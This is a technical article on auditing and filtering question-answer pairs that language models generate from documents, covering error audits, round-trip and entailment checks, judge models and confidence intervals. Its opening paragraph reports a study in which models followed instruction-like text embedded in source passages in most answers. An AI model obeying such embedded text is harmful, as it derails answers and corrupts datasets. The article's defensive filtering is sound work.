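Documents can also contain text that reads like an instruction, such as a policy notice or a template for refusing requests. Alimaskina and colleagues found that models often followed such text while writing answers instead of treating it as part of the document. On average, 88% of answers followed the inserted instruction, across six models and many kinds of instruction. Filtering out instruction-like text before the models read the passages reduced this to 13% and kept nearly all of the clean text. In a dataset, this fault appears as the same stock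 phrase or refusal in answers to unrelated questions.

### How often GPT-4 gets it wrong

Few published human audits cover pairs that GPT-4 wrote from documents, and these audits measure different things. Breuer and Meyer checked whether pairs were grounded and correct. Gill and colleagues checked whether questions about Wikipedia passages followed the guidelines given to human question writers. For *EHRNoteQA* (2024), three clinicians reviewed and corrected pairs about hospital discharge summaries. *The use of large language models* (2024) compared GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions about cancer-trial consent forms with the majority answer of human readers.

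| Audit | Generator | Sample | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breuer and Meyer | GPT-4o | 75 pairs | Not grounded | 20% |
| | | | Not correct | 15% |
| Gill and colleagues, negation | GPT-4 Turbo | 114 questions | Question broke the guidelines | 27.2% |
| Gill and colleagues, reasoning with numbers | GPT-4 Turbo | About 100 questions | Question broke the guidelines | 11.3% |
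| *EHRNoteQA* | GPT-4 | 1,000 pairs | Clinicians removed the question | 3.8% |
| | | 962 remaining pairs | Clinicians changed the answer | 35% |
| *The use of large language models* | GPT-4 | 1,335 pairs | Readers' majority chose another answer | 2.1% |

The highest figure in the table is not a rate of wrong answers. The clinicians changed some answers only because they had reworded the question, and changed others because the answers were incomplete. They removed questions that had no clinical importance or that no doctor would ask in that form, and neither reason has much to do with accuracy.

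The lowest figure also needs adjusting. The consent-form team examined 78 questions on which readers had done badly and found that most of the mistakes were the readers' own. But ten of the questions had more than one correct option, and GPT-4's stored answer was wrong in seven. That makes 17 confirmed faults in 1,335 pairs, or 1.3%, though nobody examined the easier questions in the same way. *Advantages and pitfalls in utilizing artificial intelligence for crafting medical examinations* reports that specialists reviewed 210 exam questions GPT-4 wrote without source documents and found one completely wrong answer and 13 questions with more than one possible answer. In both sets of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's usual failure was ambiguous options.

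Gill and colleagues set GPT-4 Turbo a harder task than most dataset makers do. The questions had to require reasoning about negation or numbers, and those that only asked for a stated fact counted as invalid. One of the three researchers judged the questions after they had been filtered, which meant generating eight per passage and keeping the first that passed a series of checks. Before the filters were added, only 37.5% of the negation questions and 25% of the number questions were valid in samples of 16. With the final prompt for number questions, all 16 in a small sample were valid, but only 88.7% were valid in the larger sample, so reading a dozen outputs is not enough to show that a prompt is reliable.

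People also disagree about what makes a question valid. Gill and colleagues asked 16 outside researchers to judge a smaller set, and they accepted 64.5% of the generated negation questions but only 58.1% of the human-written ones. The original judge had accepted 77.4% of the generated questions. Fu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's questions were rated about as highly as people's. Three raters scored questions about 200 passages on a scale of 1 to 3, and GPT-4's questions averaged 2.92 for being answerable from the passage, against 2.83 for the human questions. GPT-4 was given the answer and wrote only the question, so the scores don't measure how often it would have answered wrongly.

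Results from other generators don't provide a clear benchmark. In YourBench, 20 annotators judged 2,000 questions from 26 generators, including GPT-4o, and found about 85% valid after filtering, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the supplied text alone. Validity varied widely between models, and OpenAI's o3 mini reached 96% partly by asking a narrow range of routine questions. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports clear errors in 11 of 40 answers written by Google's Gemini, but those errors were identified by a judge model. Error rates were higher before GPT-4. Raters for *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020) found about 30% of machine-written answers incorrect.

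The Breuer and Meyer audit is the most relevant to a developer making ordinary training data, but it covers only 75 pairs, so its measured 15% of incorrect answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 24%. The condition of the passages also made a large difference. Excluding the 20 pairs from short or empty passages lowered the share of ungrounded pairs from 20% to 5% and the share of incorrect ones from 15% to 9%. A developer who wants fewer bad pairs from GPT-4o should check the passages before rewriting the prompt.

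## Which checks catch bad pairs?

Even with clean passages, a generator writes some bad pairs, and a developer has to find them among thousands of good ones. The checks range from simple rules to expert review, and any of them can pass a bad pair or reject a good one. Developers usually start with the checks that take the least effort, which leaves fewer pairs for the more demanding ones.

### Format rules and duplicate removal

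An ordinary program can reject pairs that have garbled characters, an empty field or an absurdly long or short answer. It can also search for leftover placeholders, stock refusals and phrases such as "according to the document". These checks run in seconds and give the same result every time.

Developers sometimes use a language model for a check that a simple rule could perform. In *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) had two models check whether a question gives away its answer, with instructions to reject a pair only if the exact answer appears in the question. Their example asks in which Indian territory the Jammu and Kashmir State Film Development Corporation promotes cinema. A text search can find the answer, "Jammu and Kashmir", in the question without a language model. The rule needs an exception for questions that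 offer a choice, such as "Is the front desk open or closed on Saturday?"

CuratorKIT, a software library for preparing training data (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), can remove duplicate pairs in three ways. The first deletes pairs whose question and answer are both identical to another pair's. The second compares the three-character sequences in two pairs, with a default similarity threshold of 0.85 for duplicates. The third compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can match paraphrases that share few words.

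Suppose the dataset about the invented Harrowmere Hospital has the question "How long does a patient wear a heart monitor from Harrowmere Hospital?" twice, once with the correct answer "48 hours" and once with "24 hours". Ignoring capitals, the two pairs share 70 of their 78 different three-character sequences, a similarity of 0.90. The near-duplicate method deletes one of them, regardless of which is right, while the exact method keeps both because the answers differ. Neither method alerts the developer that the question is ambiguous or has at least one wrong answer. It is better to group the pairs by question and look for conflicting answers before deleting anything.

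In *EvalQAG*, Soni, Rupapara and colleagues merged similar pairs as well as deleting them. They used open models from four families to generate a dataset on US renewable-energy policies. They grouped questions with an embedding similarity of at least 0.95, then joined the clearest question in each group to the highest-scoring answer, even if the two came from different pairs. This reduced 307,704 pairs to 266,788. But merging can turn two correct pairs into a wrong one. For example, a question about a homeowner's rebate can closely resemble one about a landlord's but need a different answer.

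### The round-trip check

Alberti, Andor and colleagues at Google introduced the round-trip check in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019), a year before Puri and colleagues used it. In both projects, separate models picked the answer, wrote the question and then answered that question.

In one example, the passage says that Boston took part in the first modern World Series in 1903. The first model picked "1903", the second wrote a question about when the Red Sox first went to the World Series, and the third returned "1903", so the pair passed. The quoted part of the passage does not mention the Red Sox. The second and third models both connected the name with Boston, so the check could not flag this outside knowledge.

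The team started with 8 million stretches of Wikipedia text and generated two question-answer pairs from each, one in the style of the reading dataset SQuAD and one in the style of Google searches. The check kept 2.4 million of the SQuAD-style pairs and 3.2 million of the search-style pairs. The researchers reviewed 46 kept pairs and 44 discarded ones by hand and found that 39% of the kept pairs were correct, compared with 16% of the discarded ones.

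If those small samples were typical, about a quarter of the pairs were correct before the round-trip check. The check raised that share to 39%, so most of the pairs it kept were still wrong, and it discarded roughly 40% to 50% of the correct ones. These figures come from 2019 generators, which were much weaker than GPT-4, but they show why passing a round-trip check doesn't prove that a pair is correct.

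Two projects changed the last step. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a checker that is different from the student and preferably stronger. In *End-to-End QA on COVID-19* (2020), the checker scores every possible answer in the passage and keeps the pair if the best score is high enough. This can remove unanswerable questions, but because the checker does not compare the new answer with the stored one, a good question with a wrong stored answer can pass.

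GPT-4 can both write question-answer pairs and check them. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 one or two human-made examples to imitate, and it wrote a new passage and then a question-answer pair about it. GPT-4 then answered the question again from the passage, and the team kept the pair if the two answers matched. They added the pairs to human-written training data for RoBERTa-Base, a small model that finds answers in a supplied text.

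The team tested the method on questions about COVID-19 research (CovidQA), websites' privacy policies (PolicyQA) and technical support (TechQA). For comparison, they also used pairs from T5, an older and smaller generator. The table gives the student's exact match score, followed by F1.

| Training data | CovidQA | PolicyQA | TechQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 25.8 / 50.9 | 30.6 / 58.2 | 11.1 / 39.5 |
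| With T5 pairs | 19.7 / 44.2 | 30.1 / 57.7 | 44.4 / 59.9 |
| With GPT-4 pairs, one example, unfiltered | 30.8 / 57.9 | 32.2 / 59.6 | 22.2 / 36.9 |
| With GPT-4 pairs, one example, filtered | 31.9 / 58.7 | 30.8 / 58.7 | 22.2 / 41.8 |
| With GPT-4 pairs, two examples, unfiltered | 31.2 / 55.6 | 31.0 / 59.1 | 11.1 / 36.5 |
| With GPT-4 pairs, two examples, filtered | 30.8 / 53.4 | 30.5 / 58.5 | 22.2 / 44.7 |

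GPT-4's pairs clearly helped on CovidQA, but the filter raised scores for the one-example set by only about a point and lowered them for the two-example set. On PolicyQA, the filter lowered both scores in both settings, and the filtered two-example set did no better on exact match than human data alone.

The TechQA results are nearly meaningless because the test had only nine questions, each worth 11.1 points. The T5 pairs produced the most correct answers, with four, while no GPT-4 set produced more than two. Without the filter, GPT-4's pairs gave a lower F1 score than the human pairs alone.

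The version that Samuel and colleagues published in 2024 lists the size of each training set. For CovidQA with one example, the filtered set was only about 6% smaller than the unfiltered one, so GPT-4 apparently repeated its first answer nearly every time. Other sizes are puzzling, since both TechQA sets had 775 examples with and without the filter, and the filtered two-example set for PolicyQA was larger than the unfiltered one. A filter cannot add pairs, so the sets must differ in some other way too, and the scores do not isolate the filter's effect.

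A round-trip check does not test whether the passage is correct, so it can pass a pair that repeats the passage's errors. One pair that passed the filter asks about research on the Zika virus, and its passage refers to "human and mosquito genomes sharing over 99% identity", which is false. The check would also pass a question about the mosquito genome with the answer "over 99%", or the claim that Kilimanjaro is in Kenya if the passage said so.

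Checkers miss other faults because they can see the passage. A checker with the Harrowmere leaflet can easily answer "What should they bring back with it?", but nobody could answer that question without the leaflet. A question that contains its own answer almost always passes. A program that compares exact words can also reject good pairs, since "two days" doesn't match "48 hours".

Questions that a passage should not answer need the opposite test, in which the checker must decline to answer. Alberti and colleagues made such questions by pairing each question with another part of the same Wikipedia page. The shared topic makes these pairs hard to spot, but the other part may contain the answer. In *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*, Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues (2025) tested both directions. They had GPT-4.1 remove selected facts from a passage, then kept the edited version only if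 it no longer answered the questions about those facts but still answered all the others. GPT-4.1 also did the checking, so it could miss the same fact both times.

### Checking each claim against the passage

An entailment check splits the answer into separate claims and tests whether each must be true if the passage is true. Suppose an answer generated from a leaflet says, "Patients wear the monitor for 48 hours and must not drive." A loose round-trip comparison might accept it because "48 hours" matches. An entailment check would test the driving rule separately and find no support for it in the leaflet.

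The check can also cover questions. For example, "Why must patients take the heart monitor off at night?" is based on the false premise that they must take it off. Rewriting that premise as a claim and checking it exposes the error, which a check of the answer alone could miss.

Small classifiers can check whether the source text supports an answer, using little compute. Researchers usually train them on pairs of short statements, as Aperstein and colleagues point out, while support for an answer may be spread over several sentences. A classifier can also rely too much on shared words. If a leaflet says that the patient returns the monitor to the front desk, a classifier may accept "The front desk returns the monitor to the patient," which uses nearly the same words but reverses who returns it. The classifier in IBM's Genie pipeline missed many unsupported answers.

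A large language model can check an answer against the whole passage at once. In CuratorKIT, a model lists the answer's supported and unsupported claims and gives a score from 0 to 1, with 0.7 as the default pass mark. The library stores the generator's source passage with each pair, so the model checks the answer against the same text. If the score were the share of supported claims, an answer with three supported claims and one invented one would get 0.75 and pass. For facts that matter, such as a drug dose, one unsupported claim should be enough to reject the pair.

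To test their pipeline, Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted errors in 20% of the pairs generated from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. The pipeline combined the grounding check with a separate score for general quality. When a pair failed, it tried to diagnose and fix the problem. With the smallest generator, the pipeline caught 67.0% of the planted errors. It caught only 59.8% of the answers that contradicted the passage, which should have been the easiest to find.

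Simply regenerating rejected pairs did worse, catching 53.5% of the planted errors. Retrying is risky with any imperfect check. Suppose a check randomly passes a certain mistake 20% of the time, and the generator repeats that mistake on every attempt. The chance that a bad answer gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A developer should therefore limit the number of retries and record how many each pair needed.

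An entailment check also rejects some good pairs, such as the one about Kilimanjaro's height, which could still help a student model that has to recall facts. A literal checker may reject "Monday at 8 am" as the time to return the Harrowmere monitor, because no single sentence in the leaflet states it.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Developers can also check a pair for mistakes by having a model answer the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. They keep the pair if most of the new answers agree with the stored one. The comparison usually needs a model too, because "48 hours" and "two days" should count as agreement.

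Generating several answers to each question and keeping the majority answer works well against random errors. If each answer is correct 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers is correct 94% of the time. Split votes also help find ambiguous questions. If a question about front desk hours gets "8 am to 6 pm" three times and "It is closed" twice, the question probably needs to name a day.

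The calculation fails for systematic errors, which the model repeats each time. A model that always fails to account for the weekend would answer "9 am on Saturday" to the question about returning the monitor, and five identical wrong answers would look like certainty. More samples from the same model would not help. Sampling from different models is better, unless they all make the same error.

Requiring five matching answers out of five removes more errors than requiring three, but it also removes hard questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, which makes the dataset easier.

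When a pair fails the grounding check, CuratorKIT can diagnose the failure by having the generator answer again at two lower levels of randomness. If only the less random answer passes, the software attributes the original fault to too much randomness. Repair can require up to five extra model calls for each rejected pair.

One of the filters that Aperstein and colleagues list drops pairs to which the generator assigned a low probability. It takes less compute than checks that generate further answers, since it needs only access to the generator's probabilities. But a model can assign a high probability to a false answer that resembles much of its training data.

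### Judge models

A judge model reads a pair and accepts, rejects or scores it according to written criteria. One request can check for several faults, including vague questions and incomplete answers, which simpler checks often miss. The quality of the verdict depends on the model, its instructions and whether it is given the source passage.

In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used a reviewer based on GPT-4 to check question-answer pairs about German law. The generator wrote questions at four levels. The easiest asked what a clause says, and the next were phrased as a client might ask them, without naming the law. The third level applied a clause to a short invented case, and the fourth combined at least two sections of law.

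The reviewer received a clause and up to five pairs, and gave each pair a yes or no with a one-sentence reason. It checked whether the clause could answer the question, whether the clause fully supported the answer, and whether the pair repeated another in the group. The prompt called for a strict, literal reading without outside knowledge. A pair that failed any of the three checks was rejected.

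| Level | Pairs before review | Pairs kept | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What a clause says | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| 2. A client's question | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| 3. An invented case | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| 4. Several sections of law | 441 | 441 | 0% |
| Total | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |

Bashir and colleagues write that the rejections were concentrated in the two easiest levels, where repeated paraphrases are most common. Those levels account for two-thirds of the rejections but three-quarters of the pairs, so their rejection rate was below average. The rate was highest for the invented cases, possibly because an answer about a case has to draw conclusions that the clause does not spell out.

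Reviewers could disagree even about a less complicated pair. Under section 857 of the German Civil Code, possession passes to the heir. In one of the team's sample pairs, a client asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he can access his late brother's belongings, and the answer is no. A lawyer may find that reasonable, but a strictly literal reviewer could reject it because the section does not mention courts.

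The reviewer rejected none of the 441 pairs at the fourth level, which is suspicious because these were the hardest to write. The published reviewer prompt also describes a single clause, although each of these pairs depends on several. The pairs may all be good, but a developer who gets this result should read some by hand. The team does not report comparing the reviewer's verdicts with a lawyer's, so it is also unclear how many of the 7,872 rejected pairs were bad.

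Li and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 write new questions by combining facts from related Wikipedia-based questions and adding facts from its own memory. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B then checked whether each question contained its answer, whether anyone could verify the answer objectively, and whether the answer was correct.

The two judges gave each pair that passed a score out of 12, with up to four points for educational value. Specificity, a coherent question, an answer that followed from it and relevant supporting facts were worth up to two points each. The team removed pairs that scored zero on any of these, and kept the rest only if the judges' average score was at least 8.

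The judges received the question, the answer and the generator's list of supporting facts, but no source passage. They had to judge correctness from memory, and an answer marked "unknown" passed. The prompt's example of an unknown answer is "12,453", for the population of a small town in 1987, which is the sort of figure a generator might invent. A pair with an invented figure could still get a high score, because none of the 12 points is for accuracy. This matters because the project aims to teach obscure facts, which the judges are least likely to know.

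The two sets of instructions also handle doubtful pairs in opposite ways. The German reviewer had to reject anything the clause did not state, so it probably rejected some good pairs. Li and colleagues told their judges to flag only obvious violations and pass doubtful questions, which keeps more good pairs but also more bad ones. For pairs written from documents, the German design is safer because the judge can check each pair against the document.

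In one run, Li and colleagues counted quality faults in 834,624 of 2,161,357 new pairs, or 39%. The German filter rejected 25%, but it used different criteria on a different dataset, so the two rates don't show which filter is better. A machine with eight graphics processors generated 2,075 pairs an hour and judged 15,700 an hour, so filtering added about 13% to the machine time.

Few of these projects compared their judge with people, but Soni and colleagues did. Their judge, the open model Qwen3-8B, rated pairs from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance and grounding. In an audit of 100 pairs, its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *e* is the share expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

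A judge can agree with a person at a kappa of 0.72 and still miss many bad pairs. Suppose each rejects 10 pairs out of 100. They would agree on 82 by chance, so a kappa of 0.72 means that they agree on about 95. They would then reject only seven or eight of the same pairs. If the person is right, the judge has missed about a quarter of the bad ones.

Soni and colleagues also report that filtering raised the average quality score from 8.32 to 9.06. The same judge scored the pairs for both the filter and this comparison, so removing low-scoring pairs was bound to raise the average. Relevance rose by 26% and grounding by only 2%. The filter therefore mainly removed questions the judge considered unhelpful to users, and did much less to remove answers it considered unsupported.

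### When the judge resembles the generator

A judge from the same model family as the generator was probably trained on much of the same text, so it may make the same factual errors and fill gaps in a passage the same way. For example, a generator might add that the Harrowmere monitor records the heart's electrical activity, which the leaflet doesn't say. The claim is so familiar that a related judge could easily fail to flag it as unsupported.

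A model may also favor its own style of writing, which researchers call self-preference. This can happen without a shared blind spot, since a judge can favor the generator's phrasing and still assess the facts correctly. A judge can also repeat the generator's factual mistakes without favoring its style. Hiding which model wrote a pair is unlikely to solve either problem, since the text itself stays the same.

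The evidence from these pipelines is limited. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may be lenient when it both writes and judges, and they recommend a separate, stronger judge, but they do not measure the difference. Li and colleagues had both DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model judge questions that DeepSeek had written, but they report only how the combined filter performed.

Soni and colleagues came closer to testing whether judges give higher scores to pairs from their own model family. Their Qwen judge belonged to a different family from all four generators, and when they tried GPT-OSS and Gemini as judges, the scores differed by an average of 0.6 points out of 10. One of the generators was Gemma 3, which Google bases on its Gemini research. Comparing Gemini's scores for Gemma's pairs with its scores for the others would have been a useful test, but the paper gives only the overall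 difference.

A model may miss its own errors when it checks question-answer pairs it generated. The strongest hint of this comes from the D-SCoRE pipeline, where the smaller student model did much worse when Qwen3-8B checked its own pairs, although shared blind spots may not fully explain the result. Self-checking still has some use, since GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with many of its own stored answers in the ClimaQA project.

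A developer can measure the problem by generating pairs with models from two families and having both models judge every pair. Suppose model A accepts 92% of its own pairs and 84% of B's, while B accepts 88% of A's pairs and 86% of its own. Both accept more of A's pairs, so A may be the better generator. But the gap is eight points when A judges and two when B judges, which suggests that at least one model favors its own pairs. People would have to read a sample to find out which.

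### What a second judge adds

A second judge is useful only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose 12% of 10,000 pairs are bad, and the first judge rejects 80% of the bad pairs and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 8,160 pairs, of which 240 are bad. A second judge with the same rates and independent errors would cut the 240 to 48. A second judge that tends to miss the same errors as the first, and so catches only a fifth of the remaining bad pairs, would leave 192.

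| Stage | Bad pairs | Good pairs | Total | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 | 12% |
| After one judge | 240 | 7,920 | 8,160 | 2.9% |
| After a second, independent judge | 48 | 7,128 | 7,176 | 0.7% |
| After a second judge with similar blind spots | 192 | 7,128 | 7,320 | 2.6% |

The first judge rejects 1,840 pairs, and 880 of those are good. Each second judge removes another 792 good pairs, so the one that tends to miss the same errors as the first removes about 16 good pairs for every bad one.

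If a judge rejects a share *r* of the bad pairs and a share *f* of the good ones, it multiplies the ratio of bad to good pairs by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*). Here the first judge multiplies the ratio by 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and the second judge with similar blind spots multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89. If that second judge rejected only 10% of the remaining bad pairs, the same share as it rejects of good ones, the dataset would shrink without getting any cleaner.

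The number of rejections alone is not enough to work out these rates. The German reviewer rejected 25% of its pairs. That would happen if 21% of the pairs were bad and the reviewer had the same rates as the first judge here, in which case 5.6% of the accepted pairs would be bad. It would also happen if only 5% were bad and the reviewer caught 80% of those but wrongly rejected 22% of the good ones, in which case 1.3% of the accepted pairs would be bad.

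How a developer combines two judges' scores also affects which pairs pass. Li and colleagues averaged them, so a pair with scores of 6 and 10 reaches the pass mark of 8 even though one judge scored it well below that. Requiring both judges to give at least 8 would remove more bad pairs, but also more good ones. Averaging is especially risky when one judge is the generator, because an inflated score for its own output can offset a low score from the other judge.

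### Human review

In a careful review, two people separately check each question and answer against the source passage, following written guidelines, and a third settles disagreements. Experts can catch faults that other checks miss, such as a question that no doctor would ask or a legal answer that leaves out an important exception. They can also notice errors in the passage itself. A reader without that knowledge can check whether the passage supports an answer, but may not notice if the passage places Kilimanjaro outside Tanzania.

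Human reviewers make mistakes and disagree about the rules, as they did when reviewing GPT-4's questions about consent forms and GPT-4 Turbo's questions about negation. A developer should therefore measure how often reviewers agree and clarify the guidelines before reviewers work through a large batch.

Cost is the main obstacle to human review. At two minutes a pair, one person would need 272 hours to read the 8,160 pairs that remain after the first judge. At $30 an hour, each pair would cost $1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could judge about 10,000 pairs for $1, assuming 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens per pair and no extra tokens for reasoning.

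Projects often have people write a small reference set. Soni and colleagues had two annotators write about 120 question-answer pairs, two for each of five question types on each of 12 policy documents. The generators then used some of these pairs as examples while producing a dataset more than a thousand times as large. A developer can use a similar set to test a judge, provided that it also includes bad pairs with known faults.

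People can also settle disagreements between judges. In the example with two independent judges, the second rejects 984 pairs that the first accepted, 192 of them bad and 792 good. Reading those pairs would take about 33 hours. A reviewer who made no mistakes would restore the 792 good pairs, leaving 7,920 good and 48 bad. The reviewer would never see those 48 because both judges had accepted them, so people also need to read a random sample of the accepted pairs to find them.

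## How many errors remain after checking?

A pass rate is the share of pairs that a check accepts, not the share that are correct. A judge that accepted every pair would have a pass rate of 100% but remove no errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, one judge accepted 8,160, a pass rate of 81.6%. The share of correct pairs was 88% before the check and 97.1% among those accepted.

A developer needs to know the residual error rate, the share of pairs that are still wrong after all the checks. In that example it is 2.9%, but we could calculate this only by assuming how many pairs were bad at the start. Nobody knows that starting number for a real dataset, so people have to estimate the residual rate by reading a random sample of the accepted pairs.

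### Designing the audit

Auditors have to decide whether to count wrong question-answer pairs or false claims. Suppose every answer makes four claims and one answer in ten has a single false claim. Then 10% of the pairs are wrong, but only 2.5% of the claims. The pair is usually the better unit, because a developer keeps or deletes whole pairs. If the answers are long, counting false claims as well is useful.

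They also need a written definition of an error before they start reading. The answer "Kenya" in the Kilimanjaro example is grounded but false, and the question about the hospital deposit is a fault only if the student model will not see the leaflet. Separate yes-or-no labels for "grounded", "true", "complete" and "clear without the passage", instead of a single label for "bad", let each user of the dataset pick the error rate that matters to them. The definition should also cover borderline cases, such as an answer that gives the front desk's hours but leaves out "Monday to Friday".

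Two people should label every pair without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdict. Suppose one annotator marks 14 of 400 pairs as wrong and the other marks 12, with 8 pairs marked by both. They agree on 390 pairs, or 97.5%, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.60. If a third person then decides that 4 of the 10 disputed pairs are wrong, the audit has found 12 errors in 400 pairs. Adding a few pairs with known errors would show how many errors both annotators miss.

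This audit costs about $800 at $1 a pair for each annotator, not counting the third person's time. It measures the dataset's quality but barely improves it. If 240 of the 8,160 accepted pairs are bad, deleting the 12 that the auditors found leaves 228 bad pairs.

A program should draw the sample at random from all the accepted pairs, since the first 400 rows may all come from the same few documents. Even a random sample can include too few pairs of a rare kind. Suppose 90% of the pairs come from leaflets and 10% from tables. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 table pairs, so the developer draws 200 of each kind instead. The auditors find 2 errors in the leaflet pairs (1%) and 20 in the table pairs (10%). The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. Dividing 22 errors by 400 pairs would give 5.5%, which is too high because table pairs are overrepresented in the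 sample.

In Breuer and Meyer's audit of GPT-4o, most of the ungrounded answers came from short or empty passages, which is a good reason to sample this way.

### How precise is the result?

An audit of 400 pairs gives an estimate of the error rate, and another 400 would give a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed error rate and *n* the sample size, works badly when errors are few. As NIST's *Confidence intervals* points out, its lower limit can be negative. If the auditors find no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the dataset is certain to have none.

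Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated data. With 100 data points, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

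For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 12 errors in 400 pairs, *p* is 0.03 and the formula becomes (0.0300 + 0.0048 ± 0.0174) / 1.0096, which gives 1.7% to 5.2%.

| Errors found | Pairs read | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 40 | 27.5% | 16% to 43% |
| 12 | 400 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 48 | 1,600 | 3.0% | 2.3% to 4.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

The first row uses the judge model's count from *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*. The interval is too wide to distinguish a mediocre dataset from a terrible one and does not account for the judge's own mistakes. The second and third rows show that halving the interval's width takes about four times as much reading.

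Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 pairs does not rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong answers in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. If the error rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

All these intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same passage often are not, because a generator that misreads a passage may get several pairs wrong. Suppose the 400 pairs consist of four from each of 100 passages, and errors within a passage have a correlation of 0.3. The sample is then only as informative as about 210 independent pairs, and the interval for a 3% error rate widens to between 1.4% and 6.3%. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, extends Wilson's method to samples of this kind. Drawing one pair per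 passage is simpler.

### Correcting a judge's count

A judge model can read every pair, but the share it flags as wrong is not the error rate either. Its sensitivity is the share of bad pairs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good pairs that it accepts. The flagged share is therefore sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

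true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of the pairs. The true error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 6.7%. The table shows the same result for 15,000 pairs.

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pairs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good pairs | 700 | 13,300 | 14,000 |
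| Total | 1,500 | 13,500 | 15,000 |

Nearly half of the flags are false alarms. The 6.7% figure applies to the dataset before anyone removes the flagged pairs. If the developer deletes them, 200 of the remaining 13,500 pairs are bad, an error rate of 1.5%.

The two rates have to come from a calibration set, which consists of pairs that both people and the judge have labeled. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs of comments with known labels, the model recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The team then used these rates to correct its counts for 65,704 pairs.

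Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the calibration set and the flagged share. They measure accuracy instead of error, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity used here. Suppose the rates of 0.80 and 0.95 were measured on 100 bad and 100 good pairs. Their formula then gives an interval of 0% to about 11% around the 6.7% estimate, even though the judge read all 15,000 pairs.

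Using the same 200 human labels on a random sample, rather than on a calibration set, would give a better estimate of the error rate. Finding 13 errors in 200 pairs would give a 95% Wilson interval of 3.8% to 10.8%. The calibration set would also be harder to collect, since people would have to read about 1,500 random pairs to find 100 bad ones. Planting errors would be quicker, but a judge may catch them more easily than natural ones.

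Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. At an error rate of 3%, a judge equally good at recognizing good and bad pairs would have to be right about 97% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test. For a dataset that has already passed several checks, the direct audit is usually better. The correction is more useful for comparing many batches, because one calibration set can serve them all if the judge's error rates stay the same.

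### When the correction fails

The correction cannot use the judge that did the filtering. That judge has already accepted every remaining pair, so it flags nothing, and with the rates above the formula gives an error rate of −6.7%. The result is negative whenever the flagged share is below the share of good pairs that the judge is expected to flag by mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, concludes for this case that a judge's report of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data.

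The correction is also unreliable when the judge is weak. If the judge flags good and bad pairs at the same rate, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the measured rates greatly change the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the sum minus 1, called Youden's *J*, before trusting a corrected figure. When Mistral Large judged the small model Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.09, with an interval that included zero.

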